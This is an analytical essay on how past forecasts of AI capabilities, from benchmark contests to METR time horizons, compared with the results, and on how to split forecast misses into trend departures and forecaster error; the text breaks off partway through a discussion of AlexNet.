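# What Past Surprises in AI Capabilities Show About Predicting Extreme Outcomes

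## Surprise, trend and discontinuity

Forecasters who predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when, usually give numbers and dates so that others can check them, and many of the checked predictions have been too low. In January 2026, for example, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing nonprofit METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February already reached about 12 hours. In March she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too low, and guessed that the best agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

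A miss like this could mean that AI progress jumped or that the forecast was poor. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked which explanation was right after a contest in which forecasters expected a top score of 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and the best model scored 50.3%. If forecasters overlooked a visible trend, they can improve by following it. But if progress departed from the trend, following it more closely would not have helped, and a larger departure later becomes more plausible.

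Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat more than a decade of such surprises as evidence that AI capabilities are hard to predict. This inference doesn't account for the direction of the errors. An unbiased forecaster of an erratic process should overestimate about as often as they underestimate. Errors that are nearly all underestimates look more like a bias, which forecasters can correct once they know about it.

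### Forecasts as probability distributions

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible results. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, and other percentiles divide the probability in other proportions. For example, Cotra put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40, so she gave a 60% chance to a result between them and a 20% chance to anything higher. Once the result is known, anyone can look up the percentile at which it fell.

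METR published a large update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article relaying reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the result is near the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, which gave about a one in five chance of a result at least that high. Some weeks of the year remain, but on this rough figure, the forecast she abandoned in March has so far held up better than the guess that replaced it.

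A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance happen. One forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, unless the forecaster had all but ruled out the result. Steinhardt therefore checked whether results fell inside the forecasters' stated intervals across several questions. But the questions may not be independent. If one new training method raises scores on two tests in the same year and both forecasts miss as a result, the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

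### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, and a benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell systems apart.

Cotra's forecast used a different unit, the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success. Writing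 p for that probability, t for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, one can put it as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b), so with b = 1 the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The 50% horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take humans. An agent that succeeds usually works several times faster. Its chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, another third never, and the rest some of the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who already knows the project.

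Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's 95% confidence interval for the February model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra notes that the test set held only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, though the November update uses longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, suggests that the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

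### Splitting a miss into two parts

The gap between a result and a forecast splits exactly in two once one adds a third number, the value that the earlier trend implied:

result − forecast = (result − trend) + (trend − forecast)

The amount by which a forecast misses is the departure from trend (result minus trend) plus forecaster error (trend minus forecast). A reasonable extrapolation of the data available at the time would have avoided the forecaster error.

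The size of a forecaster's miss does not show how far progress departed from the trend. Suppose the trend points to a score of 50, a forecaster predicts 35, and the result is 55. The forecaster missed by 20 points, of which 15 are forecaster error and only 5 are a departure from the trend. The two parts can also have opposite signs and cancel out. If the forecaster had predicted 55, the result would not have been a surprise, but it would still have been 5 points above the trend.

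The equation holds for any value of the trend, so that value has to be chosen fairly. Someone who draws the trend line after seeing the result can fit it to the result, which leaves no departure from the trend, or draw it through the slowest early years, which makes a jump appear almost anywhere. The trend therefore has to come from data that existed on the day of the forecast, and the measure, scale and period have to be chosen without looking at the outcome.

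The choice of scale alone can create or remove a surprise. Suppose a measure goes 10, 20, 40 in three successive years. On a linear scale, repeating the last gain gives 60 for the fourth year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, the next value is 80. A result of 80 would be 20 points above the linear forecast but would match the logarithmic one exactly. METR has a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale for time horizons, because an exponential curve fitted the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Extrapolating on a logarithmic scale would fail for a percentage score, which cannot keep doubling.

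Even when a time-horizon scale fits the data well, equal steps on it may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In its estimates, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a steady pace would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, so the plotted horizon would appear to speed up there.

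Then there is the period. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. All three figures were available when Cotra made her forecast. The leading model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had come out in late November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. Carrying those five hours forward by 13 months at each rate, and taking 40 hours as the result, splits her 16-hour miss in three quite different ways:

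| Doubling time | Trend for end of 2026 | Departure from trend | Forecaster error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 19 hours | +21 hours | −5 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | 22 hours | +18 hours | −2 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 39 hours | +1 hour | +15 hours |

If the trend is extrapolated at the historical rate, Cotra's forecast was above it and progress exceeded both, but at the faster 2025 rate, progress was on trend and nearly all of the miss was forecaster error. She knew in January that growth might have sped up, and had raised her median from just under 20 hours to 24 for that reason. Reasonable people could disagree about whether she should have raised it further, because that depends on how much weight to give a short, noisy recent period against six years of slower growth. The decomposition therefore gives a wide range of answers here. It works better when the plausible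 trends agree and the forecast is far from all of them.

### Jumps and changes of rate

Progress can depart from a trend in two ways. A discontinuity is a single jump far above the earlier trend, and researchers state its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. A change of rate is a lasting shift in how fast the measure improves, whether or not it begins with a jump.

A one-time jump and a faster trend can look the same early on. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year. It could jump 20 points at once and then continue rising by 10 a year, or it could start rising by 20 a year without a jump. After two years the score has gained 40 points in either case, so a forecaster who checks only then cannot tell which happened. After five years the gain is 70 points with the jump and 100 with the faster trend, and the gap keeps widening.

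Real data can also leave it unclear whether a jump occurred. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew a METR graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models, including the larger Mythos line. METR had argued against a jump alone. dprkay thought a jump at Mythos would fit the points quite well if the slope also became 1.63 times as steep afterwards. But a curve will fit most short series if both the size of the jump and the later slope can be adjusted, so the fit is weak evidence for either a jump or a steeper slope. Greenblatt has a simpler reading of 2025, in which progress on METR's tasks was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

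### Two kinds of extreme outcome

"Extreme outcome" can mean a very large and fast jump in capability, or a catastrophic harm caused by AI. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. The 10% refers to people affected rather than killed, so mass unemployment could meet the threshold.

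A sudden leap in AI capabilities and a catastrophe can each happen without the other. A laboratory could make a great leap and not release the system. Steady, well-forecast progress could still end in disaster if enough people used the systems for attacks, or relied on them where they fail. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses capabilities and risks in separate chapters. It treats slower, steady and dramatically faster progress up to 2030 as plausible, and sorts risks by whether harm comes from malicious use, malfunction or wider effects on society. The forecasting record consists almost entirely of capability measurements, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. An argument from wrong benchmark forecasts to catastrophic harm therefore needs further premises about who uses the systems, for what, and with which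 safeguards.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term "black swan" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. He means an event that lies outside ordinary expectations, has a very large impact, and looks explicable only afterwards. Because people's expectations differ, the same event can be a black swan for one person and not for another.

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette uses "dragon king" for an extreme event too large to fit even the heavy-tailed distribution that describes smaller events of the same kind. A distinct mechanism produces it, often positive feedback, so warning signs may appear beforehand.

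Sornette illustrates the idea with a stock market crash. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily losses were independent, the probability of three such days in a row would be one in a billion, and it would happen about once every four million years. Crashes of that size have happened many times within decades, because losses during a crash trigger further losses. A forecaster who had studied only single days, however carefully, would have badly underestimated the danger.

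Sornette presents dragon kings as a rebuttal of the black swan view, which he takes to mean that large events differ from small ones only in size and so come without warning. Taleb's definition is broader and depends on what people expected. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette credits his group with advance warnings of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese stocks, but these successes can't show how reliable the method is without a count of false alarms. For AI, the most likely candidate for a self-amplifying mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of how progress could accelerate dramatically. This feedback could appear as a change in the rate of progress well before it produced anything that looked like a jump.

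## What forecasting contests recorded and why forecasts fell short

Since 2021, several groups have collected dated forecasts of AI progress and scored them against the results. Forecasters usually underestimated benchmark scores, though they also made some large overestimates. Some of their best-known misses are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem.

### Steinhardt's contest and the MATH benchmark

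In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened its contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains free-response problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test computer vision. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses images altered to fool the system, and Something Something v2 uses short videos. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years.

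The combined forecasts for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH, 57.1% on MMLU, 70.4% on the altered images and 73.0% on the videos. The best actual scores were 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the videos and somewhat slower on the altered images, but both results fell in ranges that forecasters had given some real probability.

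The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on a coincidence. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the official result would have been the previous best of about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have counted as a small overestimate.

Forecasters in 2021 also had no real trend to follow on MATH, because the benchmark was new and researchers had tried only a few models on it. If we treat the trend as no change from 6.9%, the best score at the time, the miss of 37.6 points splits into a departure from trend of +43.4 points and a forecaster error of −5.8. The forecaster error is negative because forecasters expected more progress than a flat line implied, though still less than occurred. Their central estimate was reasonable given what they knew.

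The forecasters' range is harder to defend. Scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump as soon as people start working on them. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score went from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. Anyone who knew of a case like that should have assigned more probability to a score near 50% on MATH. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt thought at the time that even this was surprisingly fast.

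In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. The 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for a second time, even though their question stayed open for another month and Steinhardt's reasoning was already public.

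Steinhardt had listed ways MATH scores could rise, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated the gain from each. Most of them happened. He forgot that developers would also train their models on more data, and the total gain was somewhat larger than the 14 points he had found easy to imagine. Two questions are a small sample, as he notes, but his forecast for 2024 also held up. He gave a median of 80.7% on MATH and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. Barnett (2021), in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, had asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score by the end of 2024, which turned out to be 94.8%.

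### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy on earlier short-range questions, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups argued and revised their forecasts again. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022, which was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

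By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers, which the Institute scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the answers concerned AI performance: scores on MATH, on MMLU and on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

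| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Institute's summary describes the first three figures only as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes". A test score can take many values, so these are probably the chances of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. For the Olympiad, participants gave a distribution over the year of the first gold medal, so the Olympiad figure is most likely the chance of a gold medal by 2025.

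The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH from the start. In the opening stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. Some of them may have submitted before they heard of Minerva. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind miss as a warning not to underestimate progress again, but the final forecasts were still too low.

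The Olympiad gold was the biggest surprise of the four. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given about a 2.3% chance. Later forecasters had far more evidence. Traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, at one point put the probability of gold by the end of 2025 at 45%. Their comments cite Google DeepMind's silver-medal result from 2024 and OpenAI's first reasoning models. Much of the difference between 2.3% and 45% therefore reflects two years of news that the tournament's participants could not have known, although they could have allowed more for the possibility of such progress.

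### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of the survey's 421 participants. Most were early in their careers and found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress. They forecast results on five benchmarks and several measures of AI's effects on the world. Some also gave 80% intervals.

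| Question | Value when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
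| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. The forecasters' intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result about 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. The forecasters expected barely half of the revenue the companies earned, and too many of their revenue intervals were too narrow. They overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three.

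The accurate FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the whole group's figure of 40% combines errors in opposite directions.

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts. The final score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic's or OpenAI's latest model might have scored higher, in which case the forecast would have been too low instead of accurate. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

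### Time horizons in 2026

Cotra came third in that survey, but her forecast for the following year, 2026, was far off.

Because time horizons grow by multiples, the decomposition is easier to read here as a product of ratios:

result / forecast = (result / trend) × (trend / forecast)

Cotra's January median was 24 hours, the long-run trend was 20 hours, and the result was 40 hours, again taken from the work week that Faisal reports. Her miss is therefore 40/24 = (40/20) × (20/24), or about 1.67 = 2 × 0.83. Progress reached twice the trend. With this choice of trend, Cotra's upward adjustment reduced her miss from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.67, so none of the miss came from her adjustment.

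ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. This kind of error matters less for scoring Cotra's forecast than its size suggests, because she was forecasting METR's measurements and the error would move both the five-hour starting point and the 40-hour result in the same direction.

Cotra's March guess of more than 100 hours followed METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that estimate may have been too high. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Working backwards at that rate from 40 hours in late November gives only six or seven hours in early February. That is just above the bottom of METR's very wide interval for the model, so it is possible, though far from certain, that Cotra relied too much on a measurement that was high by chance. If she did, she made much the same mistake as the people who forecast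 FrontierMath just after o3.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a related question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer questions about AI every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panelists' forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

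The panel's medians almost exactly match the long-run trend. Over the 255 days from 20 April to the end of December, 1.5 hours would grow to 3.5 hours at the long-run doubling time of 210 days, or to 5.6 hours at the 2025 doubling time of 135 days. The medians are consistent with extending the long-run trend and ignoring the recent speed-up, though the panelists may have reached them in other ways.

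The final result will probably be well above the experts' and superforecasters' medians. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. If the newest models have a similar ratio, 40 hours at 50% success corresponds to about seven hours at 80%, twice what both groups expected. It would also be close to eight hours, which the median expert expected AI to reach by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. This conversion is rough, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

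Cotra had also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, which she scored in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, she had named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had done two of the easier tasks. It had beaten a Pokémon game, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where her forecast required only that AI solve the hardest problem. Of the other three, a simple visual novel was probably within reach, a coherent four-minute video was close, and she was unsure about organising a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had achieved one "in spirit", research worthy of a top mathematics journal, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

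Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look reasonable. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect AI to achieve four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of December, and the August tally was consistent with that. The surprise was mostly in the timing and mostly in mathematics, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

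### Where forecasters expected too much

The broadest check for bias comes from 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and recorded the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's forecast. If the crowd were unbiased, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and across all the questions they did.

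The even spread hid two opposite errors. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be very wrong, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

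Prieto is cautious about concluding that AI does better on tests than in the world. Several of the other measures had little to do with AI. The computing questions, for instance, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect on the economy. The 2025 survey offers some evidence against that conclusion, since even bullish forecasters guessed far too low on revenue, which is arguably the most direct measure of how useful people find AI.

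Some forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters gave a median of 65.7% and a 75% chance of a score above 52%. The result in the AI Digest survey was 40.7%. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed that survey had also expected a score clearly above 50%, because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. But the difficulty labels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

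The people with the fastest timelines also made errors of this kind. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a rapid path to superhuman AI. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user compared it with the latest results in August 2025. Its faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. The scenario also put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the end of August, when the actual best was about 75%. By the end of the year, the best score was still 80.9%.

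Despite these errors, the scenario's writers were not bad forecasters overall. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

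Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Since the same people made these forecasts in the same months that they underestimated AI, a general habit of expecting too little change can't explain their AI forecasts.

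### Testing the explanations

Hypermind's entry form may have contributed to the error. It limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so some of them could not express as much uncertainty as they felt. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who took part, later estimated that without the limit there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

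Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, made with a tool that allowed any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. The form therefore explains very little of the miss on MATH, though it may explain part of the miss on MMLU.

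The Samotsvety forecast is also evidence against weak incentives as the main cause, since the forecasters were skilled and were paid a high hourly rate. The Metaculus tournament offered prize money, yet its crowd forecasts averaged 0.70 on the logarithmic score Prieto used, compared with 2.17 across all of the site's numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the allowed range would get zero. The prizes may still have helped, since the tournament questions may have been harder, but they were not enough to bring accuracy up to the site's average.

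Incentives in the 2022 tournament were weaker in one respect, because the organisers would pay for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 only after those dates. Steinhardt suspects effort matters at least somewhat. In 2022 he thought AI experts were even worse than the forecasters, but he based this on casual conversations. When experts later gave formal forecasts with some money at stake, they did better than generalists.

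Experts in the tournament gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, and knowledge of AI probably explains part of the gap. But strong opinions about the future of AI did not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, though the difference could be due to chance.

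Old data hurt some forecasts more than others. The revenue question in the AI Digest survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting point gives $19.2 billion, and one can use this as the trend:

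30.4 − 16 = (30.4 − 19.2) + (19.2 − 16)

Of the $14.4 billion miss, $11.2 billion was a departure from trend and $3.2 billion was forecaster error, which was partly due to the old figure supplied in the survey. Most of the miss arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while tripling was at the high end of what respondents described.

An outdated baseline score seems to have made little difference to forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents started from a score of 55%, although o3 had already reached 71.7%. This should have lowered their forecasts, but the median was still too high.

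Cybench is the clearest case in that survey of people neglecting a trend. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found that many had cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Respondents also doubted that AI companies would publish high scores, because strong results on a hacking test might bring unwelcome scrutiny. The best reported score depends on both what AI can do and what companies disclose, so a forecaster can be right about capability and still get the score wrong.

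Hypermind's second forecast for MMLU was an even plainer error, because it was lower than the score already possible at the time. In July 2022 its median for June 2023 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. Asking what current systems could do together would have improved the forecast.

The 2026 forecasts fell short for a different reason. Cotra and the panel stayed close to the long-run trend, so telling them to extrapolate would not have helped. Giving more weight to recent data would have helped, but it can also make forecasts too high. This happened after o3 to forecasters who relied heavily on one new result, and Cotra may have made the same mistake after Opus 4.6.

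### Why simple extrapolation beat most forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. This result covers all 38 resolved questions, on topics from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, so it is not a finding about AI specifically.

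The reason is partly arithmetic. A forecaster who adjusts a trend is more accurate than the rule that extends it only if the adjustment goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the actual departure from the trend. If a quantity ends up 10 points above its trend, any forecast between the trend and 20 points above it is an improvement. If the quantity stays on its trend, every adjustment makes the forecast worse.

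Many of the tournament's questions concerned either slow-moving quantities whose trends continued or unlikely events that did not happen. On the unlikely events, a rule that predicts no change gets a nearly perfect score, while a careful forecaster who allows a 3% chance loses a little each time, and these small losses add up over 38 questions.

Individual adjustments also contain a lot of noise, and combining many people's forecasts cancels much of it. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. With that improvement, there was some weak evidence that the combined forecast beat the no-change rule, but it still did not beat the trend. The difference between superforecasters and experts was much smaller. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

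The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI questions. It would have kept the MATH forecast at Minerva's 50%, far below both the eventual result and the experts' median forecast of 80%. It is less clear how well the trend rule would have done, because a line through 7% in 2021 and 50% in 2022 passes 100% before the end of 2024, and a forecaster would have had to judge how much to flatten it.

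ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems forecast future events, provides a fairer test of extrapolating AI progress. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, so it would close the gap in about 15 months if the trend continued in a straight line. The Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

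Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Matching their score is easier than beating it, so the panel's dates could still prove right, but so far the straight-line projection, which gave an earlier date, has been closer.

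Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the announcement. The human score on ForecastBench dates from 2024, and the company's *Not So Fast* calls for a new competition in which people and AI systems forecast the same current questions and update their answers as news comes in. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection is reasonable because extrapolation predicted only when AI would reach a fixed score, not whether that score still represents the best human forecasters.

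## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

Extending a trend works only while the trend lasts, so forecasters also need to know how often technologies leap ahead of their trends, and how far. To find out, the research group AI Impacts studied the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 fields, from shipbuilding to superconductors.

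### The procedure

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the steps. Researchers choose a metric, such as the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collect its record values over time. For each new record, they decide whether earlier progress looks linear or exponential, leaning towards exponential when in doubt. They then compute the average yearly rate between the first and last points of the earlier trend. If the trend is exponential, they work with the logarithm of the metric, which turns the curve into a straight line. The size of the jump in years is

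D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

Here y₀ is the previous record, set in year t₀, y₁ is the new record, set in year t₁, and r is the earlier yearly rate. The size of the jump equals the excess over the trend divided by r. Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

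AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. The formula subtracts the time that passed, so a metric that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once does not count as a jump.

The last step is to judge whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, a new record can land far above the best-guess line without being very surprising. For book production, for instance, AI Impacts had one figure for every 50 or 100 years, so a point a century ahead of the curve was unremarkable. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed "robust", and only 20 of 88 did. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, made these judgements without a formal test and expects that closer checking might change the list of large, robust events by one or two entries, but not by more than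 three.

### AlexNet and chess

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs using 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) calls this win the major breakthrough in the field. A program gets five guesses per photograph, and its error rate is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012.

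Before AlexNet, the error fell by 2.4 points in one year. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, which is 3.9 years of progress at that rate. Only one year had passed, so this was a jump of about three years of progress.

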